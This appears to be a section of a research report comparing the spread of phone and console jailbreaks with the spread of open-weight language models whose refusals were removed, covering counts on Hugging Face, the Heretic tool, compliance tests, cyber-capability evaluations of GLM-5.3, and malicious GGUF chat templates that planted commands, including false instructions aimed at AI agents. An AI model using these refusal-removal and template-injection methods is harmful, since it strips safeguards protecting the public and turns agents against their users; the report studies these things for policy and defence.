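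Apple fixed the security holes with each update, so every new version of iOS needed a new jailbreak, and these took longer and longer to find. By Freeman's account, the wait was 98 days for the iPhone 4S and 136 days for iOS 6. Four developers ended the second wait when they released evasi0n on February 4, 2013. It combined at least five previously unknown bugs, according to MacRumors' *Evasi0n Jailbreak Installed on 1.7 Million Devices Since Monday Release* (2013). Users ran it from an ordinary Windows, Mac or Linux computer.

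Freeman published counts of the iOS 6 devices that contacted Cydia:

| Time in 2013 | Devices |
|---|---|
| February 4, after six hours | 0.8 million |
| February 5 | 1.7 million |
| February 7 | 6.9 million |
| March 2 | 14.1 million |
| About March 20 | 18.2 million |

MacRumors' *iOS 6.x Jailbreak Evasi0n Hits Seven Million Installs in Four Days* (2013) breaks the February 7 figure into 5.15 million iPhones, 1.35 million iPads and 400,000 iPod touches, a total of 6.9 million that the press rounded to seven million. The third version of JailbreakMe, a web-based tool, had 1.4 million downloads in its first nine days in 2011. Freeman attributed the difference to the long wait.

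Most of evasi0n's users had probably jailbroken a device before. MacTrast's *Cydia is Running on Over 22 Million iOS Devices* reports that figure for shortly before evasi0n's release. In March, a month after the release, about 23 million devices on all iOS versions had contacted Cydia in the previous month. The two totals may not measure quite the same thing, but their closeness suggests that few of the first 14 million users were newcomers. The rush is therefore better evidence of how fast existing users can take up a new tool than of how fast their number grows.

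All of these figures come from Freeman, who ran Cydia and benefited from its reputation. No one else was in a position to count.

### A router whose source code became public

Linksys began selling its WRT54G home router in December 2002. In June 2003 the programmer Andrew Miklas pointed out on a Linux developers' mailing list that the router's firmware contained Linux and other programs under the GNU General Public License. This licence lets a company use the code for free, but only if it offers its customers the source code of what it ships. Linksys, which the network company Cisco was then acquiring, published the source code that July.

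Hobbyists could read how the router worked, change the software and load their version through the router's own update page, without having to bypass a lock. A small firm called Sveasoft soon sold subscriptions to an improved version. In January 2004 volunteers started OpenWrt, which became a complete Linux system for routers, with thousands of optional packages. DD-WRT followed in January 2005. Its founder, Sebastian Gottschall, started from Sveasoft's code and offered a free version controlled through menus in a web browser.

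The new firmware gave cheap routers features of more expensive ones, such as prioritizing some traffic or extending another router's signal. The same menus let users raise the radio's power or pick channels that were illegal in their country, which later drew regulators' attention.

In late 2005 Linksys switched the WRT54G to a different operating system and halved its memory, so the usual custom firmware no longer fitted. But it also released a separate model, the WRT54GL, that kept Linux and the larger memory, and sold it to hobbyists for more than a decade. OpenWrt and DD-WRT had no central store that every device contacted, so there is no count of their users comparable to Freeman's.

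### How long the packaging took

| Device | First break or opening | Tool for ordinary owners | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRT54G router | Source code, July 2003 | DD-WRT, January 2005 | 18 months |
| iPhone | First break, July 2007 | JailbreakMe, October 2007 | Under 4 months |
| PS3, hypervisor attack | January 2010 | None | |
| PS3, signing flaw | Talk, December 29, 2010 | Hotz's firmware, January 8, 2011 | 10 days |

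The router row makes the process look slower than it was, since people with some technical knowledge could install other custom firmware before DD-WRT existed. PSJailbreak has no row because its makers worked in secret, and even the members of fail0verflow said they had no idea who the makers were.

The difficulty of the original break doesn't explain these intervals. People found the PS3's signing flaw only after four years of failed attempts, yet they turned it into a usable tool faster than any other break in the table. By then people had already built tools for the console, and thousands of owners were waiting for the next one. Hotz's attack on the hypervisor also took expertise, but it depended on soldering and luck, so nobody could distribute it as a download.

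Few people did the first step of finding a way past a device's restrictions. Four developers made evasi0n for a group of users that soon numbered 18 million, and Hotz published the PS3 key on his own. The people who packaged such work for others were often different and had different aims. PSGroove was a copy of a commercial product, and others changed it within days. DD-WRT grew out of code that Sveasoft had been selling. Developers who left piracy features out of a tool could not stop others from adding them to copies.

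### Did consoles fall because hobbyists were locked out?

At the Berlin talk, fail0verflow and Michael Steil argued that the PS3 resisted hacking for so long because skilled hobbyists had little reason to break it. In their account, these hobbyists break consoles to run Linux or their own programs, and pirates then reuse what they find. The PS3 let hobbyists run such software, so they left it alone until Sony closed it.

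Steil's main evidence is a table of thirteen devices, with the time each took to fall and the motive of those who broke it:

| Device | Time until broken | Motive | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameCube | 12 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
| Xbox | 4 months | Linux, homebrew | Piracy |
| PSP | 2 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
| Xbox 360 | 12 months | Linux, homebrew | Leaked keys |
| Wii | 1 month | Linux | Piracy |
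| iPhone | 11 days | Homebrew, SIM lock | Piracy |
| iPad | 1 day | Homebrew | Piracy |
| PS3 | 4 years | Piracy, homebrew | |

Steil lists homebrew or Linux as a motive for hacking twelve of the thirteen devices, along with piracy in the case of the PS3. The exception is the PlayStation 2, which hackers broke only for piracy. The PS3 went unhacked far longer than any other device with a known date. But counting from September 2009, when Sony released the model without Linux, hackers took about 12 months to break it, the same as for the Xbox 360, which had comparable security.

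fail0verflow's conduct fits the explanation. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* reports that the group named the loss of Linux as its motive. Before the talk, the group had used the dongle's method to get Linux running again, even on the slim model. The second half of the claim holds for the signing flaw, which hobbyists found and which enabled piracy within two weeks.

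There is a good deal of evidence on the other side, though, and some of it comes from the same people.

The first PS3 tool that worked for ordinary owners was a commercial dongle that came with a program for running copied games. Steil concedes that piracy seems to have been a key motivation for it. Hobbyists then reused the work of people who served pirates, which is the reverse of the theory. Readers of his post also doubted that anyone could have developed and made the dongle in the four months after Sony's April update. Sony had removed Linux support from the slim model earlier, which leaves enough time, but nobody knows when the work began or why.

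Piracy also came first on the PS3's two rivals, the Wii and the Xbox 360. In the transcript of *Console Hacking 2010* (Chaos Communication Congress, 2010), a speaker says that chips for playing copied discs had left the Wii "pretty much broken from the beginning". He adds that hackers had completely broken the Xbox 360's disc drive, but moves on because the group did not care about piracy. Steil's table also leaves out the drive hack, so it cannot show that hackers seldom work for piracy. One of his defenders agreed in the comments that the hack dated from 2006, well before homebrew ran on the Xbox 360, and that the table should perhaps have a row for it.

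The table lists one month for the Wii, but the speakers dated their first unapproved program on it to the congress of December 2007, about a year after the console went on sale. The one month must refer to some earlier, more limited hack.

The PS3's Linux option kept hackers content, but it also helped them attack the console. Some Linux users had already found a way around the block on 3D graphics, which Sony then closed. One commenter points out that Hotz used Linux on the console to attack the hypervisor, so Sony's "security concerns" had some basis. The iPhone also complicates the idea that official access keeps hackers content. Jailbreaking kept growing for years after Apple gave outside developers an official route in July 2008. Apple's strict store rules made this route much more limited than Linux on the PS3, but it did meet much of the demand for more programs.

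The PS3 is the only device in the table that allowed Linux from the start, but it also had one of the most elaborate security systems, and Steil finds that devices with better security take longer to break. This one case cannot show whether Linux support or stronger security delayed the hack. Steil told the audience that correlation is not causation, then wrote that the PS3 might never have been hacked if Linux had not been removed. The evidence supports the more modest claim that removing Linux gave several very capable people a reason to attack the console and their work made piracy easier than the dongle had, though pirates would probably have got in anyway.

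### What did owners use the tools for?

Steil's table covers the motives of the people who broke the devices. The tools had thousands of times as many users, who may have wanted other things. Freeman's counts don't show why people used the tools, because a phone that contacted Cydia could belong to someone who wanted a new look for the home screen, an unlocked SIM or free copies of paid apps. The makers of the Wii's Homebrew Channel, a menu for starting hobbyist programs, counted a million users by September 2010. That figure is closer to a measure of homebrew use, but the hobbyist programs came to include loaders for copied games.

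Hackulous, the group behind the best-known app for installing pirated iPhone software, shut down at the end of December 2012. The jailbreaking tool evasi0n appeared five weeks later and still drew record demand. Other sources of pirated apps existed, so this shows only that jailbreaking did not depend on the most popular one.

Modders' statements about their motives should be read with some caution, because claiming to work for homebrew offers legal protection and a better reputation. One anonymous commenter on Steil's post admitted developing a hack for piracy and adding anti-piracy features only as legal cover. Another commenter, defending the Xbox 360's homebrew hackers, insisted that they had only ever wanted homebrew. Both may be right about the people they knew. Modders' motives matter little for the forecast in this case, since the same download served every purpose and its authors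 could not tell users apart.

Owners also took on risks, because a jailbreak switches off the check that a program comes from an approved source, and its users then install software from strangers. In 2015 the security company Palo Alto Networks described KeyRaider, malware that spread through unofficial Cydia sources and stole the logins of more than 225,000 Apple accounts. Careful modders tried to protect their users. The fail0verflow members signed the Homebrew Channel's updates so that nobody could install a fake one. They used the same signing method as Sony, but with proper random numbers. They also spent much of their time on a tool for repairing Wiis, because the console's software was so fragile that a small mistake could ruin it.

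### What share of owners took part?

Only a small minority of owners modified their devices, even when the evasi0n jailbreak was most popular. Apple (2013) reported nearly 300 million devices on iOS 6 a week before evasi0n's release, and had sold about 500 million iOS devices in all.

| Group | Modified | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiis with the Homebrew Channel, 2010 | 1 million | 73 million sold | 1.4% |
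| iOS 6 devices, after four days | 6.9 million | 300 million in use | 2.3% |
| iOS 6 devices, after six weeks | 18.2 million | 300 million in use | 6.1% |
| All iOS devices, March 2013 | 23 million | 500 million sold | 4.6% |

The Wii figure leaves out owners who used only a chip to play copied discs, so the share of modified Wiis was higher. There is no usable count of modified PS3s, only Sony's total of more than 41 million consoles sold by January 2011.

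Nobody published a share for iPhones alone, but the counts allow an estimate. iClarified's *18 Million Devices Were Jailbroken Before Apple Blocked Evasi0n With iOS 6.1.3* (2013) reports that 13.8 million of the 18.2 million devices were iPhones, or 76%. If the same was true of all 23 million devices that used Cydia in a month, about 17.4 million of them were iPhones. Apple's quarterly results add up to roughly 319 million iPhones sold by the end of 2012:

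17.4 million ÷ 319 million ≈ 5.5%

Many of those phones were no longer in use. If that was true of a quarter of them, the modified share of working iPhones rises to about 7%. A range of 5 to 8% seems reasonable for early 2013, when the practice was near its peak.

The people counted in these shares had to find a tool, trust it and risk their warranty or their device. Even the Wii's 1.4% came to a million households, and a small team served them.

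## Have tools for altering open models spread in the same way?

Every owner of a jailbroken iPhone had to run a tool on that phone, whereas one person can remove the refusals from an open model and publish the altered file for everyone else to download. These published copies, called uncensored models, are easier to count than modified consoles, and several researchers have counted them. They found that the work is divided much like it is among modders, with a fairly small number of people altering the models and a mostly different group packaging the results.

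The trade is more open than it was for consoles, though. People download altered models and the tools for making them from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are ordinary, legal websites (WYSU, 2026). Andy Ogles, one of the members of the US House of Representatives who watched a demonstration of altered models in late April 2026, described such material as available on "kind of the black market".

### The 10a Labs count

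The most detailed study of this supply is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The company searched Hugging Face with 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything published by 15 accounts already known for uncensored models. It collected 17,727 repositories (a repository is the page that holds a model's files) from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then sorted them:

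| Category | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| Merges of several models | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |
| False positives | 5,367 |

An original is a model whose publisher removed the refusals, by whatever method. A compressed copy is a repackaged version, usually quantized.

All of these numbers depend on GPT-5's labels. 10a Labs ran the classifier once and did not compare its labels with human ones, so there is no estimate of how many ordinary models it wrongly included or how many uncensored ones it wrongly excluded. The study also leaves out private repositories and other hosts, such as the Chinese site ModelScope. It counts repositories, so the same weights can be counted more than once.

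An earlier count used a different method and got similar results. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, trained a classifier to identify uncensored models from their descriptions and the models and datasets they came from. On labelled examples, 98.85% of the models it classified as uncensored had that label. It identified 11,598 uncensored models by July 2025. About three quarters of these were compressed copies, compared with about two thirds in the 10a Labs data.

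Despite the high precision, the definition of "uncensored" is a problem. The most downloaded "uncensored" model on the list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary release that nobody had altered. Its 20 million downloads are weak evidence of demand for models without refusals.

### Three accounts behind half the copies

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers, who alter models, and at least 1,011 redistributors, who repackage models altered by others. Only 24% of the producers also redistribute, and 61% published a single model.

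Redistribution is far more concentrated. Three accounts published 4,205 of the compressed copies, or 52% of the total: mradermacher (2,905), Triangle104 (936) and RichardErkhov (364). RichardErkhov's profile lists an affiliation with "Team mradermacher", so one group may have published about 40% of all copies. The group has a public place for requests, with about 3,000 discussions so far, where users can ask for a model in a format that suits their machine.

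Each original has an average of 2.4 compressed copies. One account, huihui-ai, published 192 originals, and other people made roughly 1,800 compressed copies of them, more than nine each. The average for everyone else's models is about 1.9.

Copies of a model on other accounts stay up when the original disappears. Hugging Face no longer hosts Triangle104's profile or models, but 10a Labs reports that copies persist elsewhere. Free imitations of the PS3 dongle likewise stayed in circulation after the Australian ban.

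Some redistributors of uncensored models also serve people who want ordinary ones. RichardErkhov had converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, of which the 364 uncensored ones made up about 1.4%. (The study gives 6%, which does not fit its totals.) *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer of developers who compress and adapt the big companies' releases. According to Hugging Face (2026), independent developers' share of all downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. People sharing uncensored models could therefore use a distribution system that already existed for other reasons, whereas iPhone modders had to build their own, Cydia.

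### What automation changed

Removing refusals used to require some knowledge of a model's internals and a willingness to write code. Heretic, a tool that the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released in November 2025, automated most of that work. 10a Labs found 132 models made with it that month, 55.5% of the month's originals.

| | January 2024 to October 2025 | November 2025 to early March 2026 |
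|---|---|---|
| Original models per month | About 89 | About 338 |
| Producers by the end of the period | About 640 | Over 1,055 |
| New producers per month | About 29 | About 92 |

The last row is calculated from the row above it. The producer figures appear to be running totals, which can only go up, so the rate of new producers is the better comparison. That rate roughly tripled, while output nearly quadrupled.

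It is unclear how much of the increase Heretic caused. It accounts for a little over half of the new originals, or about 185 a month. The remaining 150 or so a month are still well above the old average of 89. Some of these may also have been made with Heretic, because 21% of all originals have no indication of how they were made and another 17% are labelled with the general method but no tool. An average over 22 months would also hide any growth already under way by the autumn of 2025.

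Another dataset makes it less likely that the jump just continued an old trend. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tracked uncensored models on Hugging Face until early September 2025 and found that growth had recently slowed, apparently because fewer notable new models were coming out. Output rose sharply two months later, and more than half of it carried Heretic's name, which is good evidence that the tool contributed to the rise. The size of its effect is less certain than the two averages suggest.

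The tool's users were also more likely to publish more than one model. About 49% stopped after one, compared with 69 to 75% of people who used fine-tuning. One account altered models from 72 families in 79 days.

No phone jailbreak matched that speed. Apple could patch the flaws a jailbreak used, but a developer cannot update a model that people have already downloaded. Heretic also works on many models from different companies without anyone having to find a new flaw in each.

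The delay before automation looks more like the delay with router firmware. The research paper that explained how a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal came out in June 2024, 17 months before Heretic. DD-WRT came 18 months after Linksys released its source code. But people who only wanted an uncensored model didn't have to wait for Heretic, because others had been publishing such models since at least 2023. Using a wide definition and including copies, Lin and colleagues counted 42 new ones in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025.

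### Why did applications grow first?

10a Labs also searched GitHub for programs built on uncensored models. Of 44,705 candidates, it kept the 1,643 that use, recommend or default to such a model. Developers created about 30 of these programs a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, several months before Heretic existed, so new models made with Heretic cannot have started the acceleration.

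10a Labs attributes the rise to Ollama, the program that runs local models with one command and has its own online library of models, called a registry. Of the applications, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Thirty percent use models from Dolphin, an uncensored family available in Ollama's registry, and 109, or about 7%, use models by huihui-ai, the producer with all those copies.

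Developers mostly chose from a few models that were easy to install and ignored the thousands of others. One pair of hacking tools in the data runs on Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral, which was already an old model by then. A fourfold increase in the number of uncensored models helps these developers very little, since hundreds of applications can be built on a single well-known model that is easy to get.

The evidence for Ollama's role is weaker than that for Heretic's. 10a Labs writes that Ollama's distribution "matured" in mid-2025 but doesn't measure this or tie it to a particular change. Ollama is also commonly used to run any local model, so its name would appear in many of these instructions whatever had caused the growth. AI coding assistants were improving over the same months and made small programs quicker to write, which could explain some of the growth. The timing does rule out the explanation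 that more altered models lead directly to more use.

Most of the applications are obscure. The 1,643 applications have a total of about 11,600 GitHub stars (bookmarks from users), or seven each on average. General chatbots make up 37% of the applications, cybersecurity tools 16%, and document-processing programs another 16%.

GPT-5 is one source of doubt about what the programs are for, and the study's categories are another. 10a Labs classified 411 of the programs (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware, and all the others as "ambiguous". It had no category for harmless programs, so the study cannot show how many of the remaining 75% have an ordinary purpose, as a tool that summarises documents probably does.

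### A small share of a very large site

The counts differ because the definitions do, but all of them come to well under 1% of the models on Hugging Face.

| Count | Date | Uncensored models, including copies | Approximate share of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | 0.4% |
| 10a Labs, without datasets | March 2026 | 12,182 | 0.6% at most |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | 0.2% |

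The last figure, from *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), covers only models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", so it does not mean that the number fell between March and July.

Their share of downloads is lower still. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models, with figures missing for about a tenth of the repositories. One ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million by itself. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, a community article from October 2025, puts the site's total at 45.4 billion:

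43.1 million ÷ 45.4 billion ≈ 0.09%

This comparison makes uncensored models look rarer than they are among chatbots, because most downloads from Hugging Face are of small software for jobs such as sorting text or recognising speech. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) attributes 9.5% of the top 50 publishers' downloads, or about 3.5 billion, to decoders, the type of model behind chatbots. The 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models equal 1.2% of that figure. Including smaller publishers' decoders would lower the percentage somewhat.

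A few accounts receive most of the downloads of uncensored models. In Sokhansanj's data, five of the 1,303 accounts received 60.6% of the downloads and twenty received 85.8%. The largest was again mradermacher, with 21.5%. Downloads are also concentrated across Hugging Face as a whole, where the 200 most popular models, about one in ten thousand, account for roughly half of the total. About half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads, so a long list of uncensored models includes many that hardly anyone has tried.

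### Why a download is not a user

Freeman's iPhone figures counted devices that contacted Cydia, whereas Hugging Face counts requests to its servers for certain files. According to its *Models Download Stats*, even a request that only checks whether a file exists adds one to the total. Someone who copies a whole repository with six compressed versions of a model adds six. A company that loads the model on a new cloud machine every morning adds one each day.

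Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, had access to better records. They counted each user at most once a day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Their total through August 2025 was 2.2 billion, about a twentieth of the public total. At the same ratio, the 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models would fall to about 2 million. The true number is probably higher, because much of the automatic traffic goes to models from before 2023. Nobody knows how many people either figure represents, since one person may try dozens of models.

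People can also fake downloads. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported on a malicious repository that posed as an OpenAI privacy tool. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The Hacker News suspected that someone had inflated the number to make the repository look trustworthy.

Other errors make download counts understate use. Hugging Face's counter misses downloads from Ollama's registry and copies that people pass on themselves. A business can also download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Lin and colleagues describe an erotic role-play service with over 14,000 active users that ran on two Dolphin models. Because download counts don't reliably measure use, the 1.2% of downloads above should not be compared with the estimated 5 to 8% of iPhones that were jailbroken in early 2013.

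### Paying for a model that is free

Users of such services could download the model for free, so they are paying for someone else's hardware and a convenient website. Lin and colleagues confirmed that 52 websites ran uncensored open models in 2025. About 71% charged users, through subscriptions or credits. The most common service was erotic role-play, which 37 sites offered, while 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Nearly half of the 52 sites used at least one model whose licence prohibited commercial use.

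Venice.ai is the most developed business in the 10a Labs study. It sells access to 144 models, including well-known ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, alongside several that it advertises as uncensored. The cheapest of these costs $0.20 per million input tokens, and another was altered with Heretic.

Venice also commissioned the creator of Dolphin to make an uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Venice says this version refuses 2.2% of requests. The usual redistributors then made 73 compressed copies. 10a Labs found 77 projects on GitHub that use either this model or Venice's paid service, including at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals.

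Venice's model moved from a company to hobbyists, as the PS3 dongle and Sveasoft's router firmware did, but Venice had originally bought it from a hobbyist. Its release also did not undercut Venice's business, because someone with a free copy of a 24-billion-parameter model still needs a computer that can run it, whereas a PS3 owner with the free software no longer needed the dongle.

Large resellers have mostly stayed out of this market. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies.

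### Malware in the copies

Downloading a model from a stranger carries some of the same risk as installing an app from an unofficial Cydia source. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, November 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found malicious files in five repositories, from two publishers. At least four of the five had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names.

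One publisher, Mir2k, had hidden a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. The program sat after the end of the model's data, where runtimes never read, so the model worked normally. Mir2k later changed the chat template, a small script in the file that prepares each conversation for the model. The new template made the model begin every answer with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it. The other publisher, timdedid, targeted AI agents. When a user typed a certain phrase, the template inserted a false instruction to download and run a script.

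One of Mir2k's files had "Huihui" in its name, like the models of the popular producer huihui-ai. The disguise suits the way these models spread, because users are used to getting a well-known producer's models from unfamiliar accounts.

The five repositories had 2,428 downloads between them. Düzgün calls these downloads victims in the article's title, but notes in the text that the number of people may be lower. The number of infected computers is probably much lower, at least for Mir2k's models, because people who downloaded them before the template changed never saw the command. KeyRaider, the iPhone malware, reached far more people. But a scan detects only the tricks it was built to detect, so five repositories is a minimum.

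Two days after the report, Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. Like the harmless copies, an exact copy of one malicious file had outlasted removal and was still available from Ollama, where it had 173 downloads.

### Toolmakers who hold back

Some people who can remove refusals choose not to share the result. DwarfStar's author, antirez, made a steering vector for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but did not publish it. By antirez's account, it removed the model's refusals completely.

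In an online discussion of Goedecke's post, antirez said that someone able to work out the right examples could already do the same with the program's documented steering feature. But antirez was unsure about people who would only copy and paste a finished file, and so held it back.

Weidmann released Heretic publicly and regards refusals as censorship. "It turns a model into an answering machine," Weidmann told Stokel-Walker. Andrew Arditi, who led the 2024 research on the refusal direction, told the same reporter that he felt "a bit torn."

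Withholding a file probably has a small effect. When fail0verflow explained its method but held back the PS3's keys, Hotz published one within days. DwarfStar's users likewise have the method but not the file, and anyone who doesn't want to apply the method can download an uncensored model made by someone else. By mid-2025, Lin and colleagues had found six public scripts for abliteration. Withholding a file does keep it from people who wouldn't make the effort to create their own, but only until someone else supplies them.

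### Has steering spread as far as altered weights?

Nobody appears to have measured how many people use steering to remove refusals. The studies by 10a Labs, Sokhansanj, and Lin and colleagues all count published models, so they miss people who steer a model at home and publish nothing. DwarfStar's stars and the few reactions to llama.cpp's feature request don't count users of steering either.

Altered weights have very likely spread much further than steering vectors. People can run altered weights in Ollama like any other model, whereas few programs support steering vectors. That could change quickly if a convenient program began to offer ready-made vectors. The counts on Hugging Face might not show the change, because the files are small enough for people to email to one another.

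## What happens when a model's refusals are removed?

An uncensored model answers most of the requests that the original model would decline, and usually keeps most of its other abilities. This fits a 2024 finding by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends on a small part of a model's internal state. The extra answers don't necessarily help anyone do harm, because a model can answer a harmful request badly.

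### From 19% to 80%

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models from the main families and sizes on Hugging Face, and five unmodified ones, on the same 50 unsafe prompts. Another AI model drafted the prompts, and Sokhansanj revised them by hand. The study avoided the well-known lists of harmful prompts because people may have used those lists to train the uncensored models. All but three prompts were plain requests with no attempt to trick the model.

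GPT-5 judged whether each answer complied with the request, counting partial answers as compliance but not nonsense. Its judgments matched Sokhansanj's on 99.7% of a sample of 300 answers. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified ones with 80.0%.

An unmodified 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek accounts for much of the 19.2%. It complied with 39% of the prompts, while the other four models averaged about 14%. Some prompts tested Chinese rules on matters such as social stability. Unmodified models answered these prompts fairly often, and many people outside China would not call them unsafe. Removing refusals raised compliance with harmful instructions, such as designing a phishing scam, from almost zero to more than 75%. Compliance rose least for prompts about bias and stereotypes, perhaps because the people who remove refusals care less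 about those.

Larger models were not consistently more compliant. A copy with about 14 billion parameters ranked sixth, and a file compressed to 5 bits per weight ranked second. A model that fits on a gaming computer can therefore be as compliant as one several times its size.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* compares altered models with the models they came from, by the share of harmful prompts they answered:

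| How the copy was made | Original | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Abliteration | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging with other models | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

In the last two rows, people merged or compressed models that already answered most harmful prompts. Those rows show that merging or compressing an uncensored model doesn't restore its refusals. The original models differ from row to row, so the table can't show which method removes refusals most thoroughly.

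In a 2026 pilot, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, tested how models respond to requests for help with terrorism. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each prompt got one answer, with no follow-up or retry after a refusal. Two of the models were uncensored copies that anyone could download, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

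Two models are too few for a reliable average, and the pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that the organisation plans to test. The other models also supplied some of the content requested. Across all 27 models, only 57% of responses were full refusals, and another 15% warned the user or declined at first but then supplied the content. When the testers changed only the stated purpose of a technical request, from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Removing refusals therefore makes less difference to a user who is willing to lie about their purpose than to one who states it openly.

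### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and released its weights about two weeks later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic tested how easily an attacker could get the model to take part in simulated cyberattacks (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Their techniques worked on GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

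In the blog post *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) reports the results of trying each technique for getting past a model's refusals 50 times. A cover story about a security exercise worked in 64% of attempts, and tampering with the model's written reasoning worked in 92%. With the refusals removed from its weights, the model complied every time.

Removing the model's refusals cost about $4,400 in computing, and Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the altered version refused 2% to 12%. Other people put modified versions online within days of the model's release.

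An outsider could try only one of the three techniques, the cover story, on both models, because Anthropic's service doesn't let users write Claude's reasoning or access its weights. Claude refused the cover story. For the other two techniques, the comparison shows the protection gained by keeping a model on the company's own servers, but it is little evidence of how well either company trained its model to refuse.

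Vonk points out that Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor to its own models. Anthropic writes that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards". Z.ai says it held the weights back for those two weeks to finish its safety evaluation and strengthen the model. Both statements could be true, because users could still remove any refusals Z.ai added in that time.

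### What does removal cost in ability?

The measured losses are mostly small, but they depend on the test. Anthropic found no drop in GLM-5.3's score on science questions. The popular producer huihui-ai published an altered copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B that had about 216,000 downloads when someone compared it with the original:

| Test | Original | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 84.4% | 83.8% |
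| TruthfulQA, one correct answer | 40.3% | 34.5% |
| TruthfulQA, several correct answers | 58.3% | 51.4% |

The difference on MMLU is small enough to be chance. The copy did clearly worse on TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, such as the belief that juice fasts detoxify the body. Arditi and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2024. Perhaps removing a model's refusals also makes it more likely to repeat common beliefs, or perhaps the questions resemble the ones that trigger refusals. The comparison doesn't test either explanation. For someone who uses such a model to look things up, the loss of six or seven points on TruthfulQA matters more than the MMLU score suggests.

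Some modified models also give unusable responses more often. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 2.6% of the modified models' responses were nonsense and another 0.6% were errors, while the unmodified models produced neither. Some of the modified models had also been compressed or merged, so removing refusals may not be the only cause.

Results differ between copies partly because some makers changed the model more than others. Huihui-ai calls its method a crude proof of concept, and a more careful edit of the same Qwen model might have hurt its performance less. Fine-tuned copies often differ more from the original, because their makers want a new style or skill as well as fewer refusals. Lin and colleagues describe one uncensored model whose maker trained it on 47 datasets, for purposes including programming, erotic role-play and medical advice. Any difference between such a model and its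 original reflects all of that training.

How readily an altered model complies also depends on the original model. In Sokhansanj's test, altered versions of Meta's Llama were among the least compliant. Unmodified Qwen refused even more than unmodified Llama, yet some of its altered versions were among the most compliant, so an original model's strong refusals don't reliably carry over. Microsoft's Phi family made up 3.5% of uncensored models before March 2025 and 1.4% afterwards. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's refusals are harder to remove, but a loss of interest in Phi could also explain the drop.

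### Willing but not able

Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5.2, shows how far a model's willingness to help can differ from its capability, even without modification. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible military or criminal uses. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called the model's safeguards mixed and found that they allowed help with developing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws.

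GLM-5.2 scored zero, though, on an Anthropic test of 100 tasks that each required taking full control of an open-source program. Removing whatever refusals it still had would hardly have helped an attacker with these tasks. About two months later, its successor, GLM-5.3, scored 4%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability, scored 6%.

How close GLM-5.3 has come to the best American models depends on how the tests are scored. In another of Anthropic's tests, on known flaws in Chrome, it built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The US centre, whose assessment Vonk summarises, gave partial credit and counted the best of three attempts. It scored GLM-5.3 at 61.1% on the same benchmark and the best American model at 100%, and estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind overall. Both evaluators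 tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so these gaps reflect ability alone.

A third evaluator, the security company Irregular, tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

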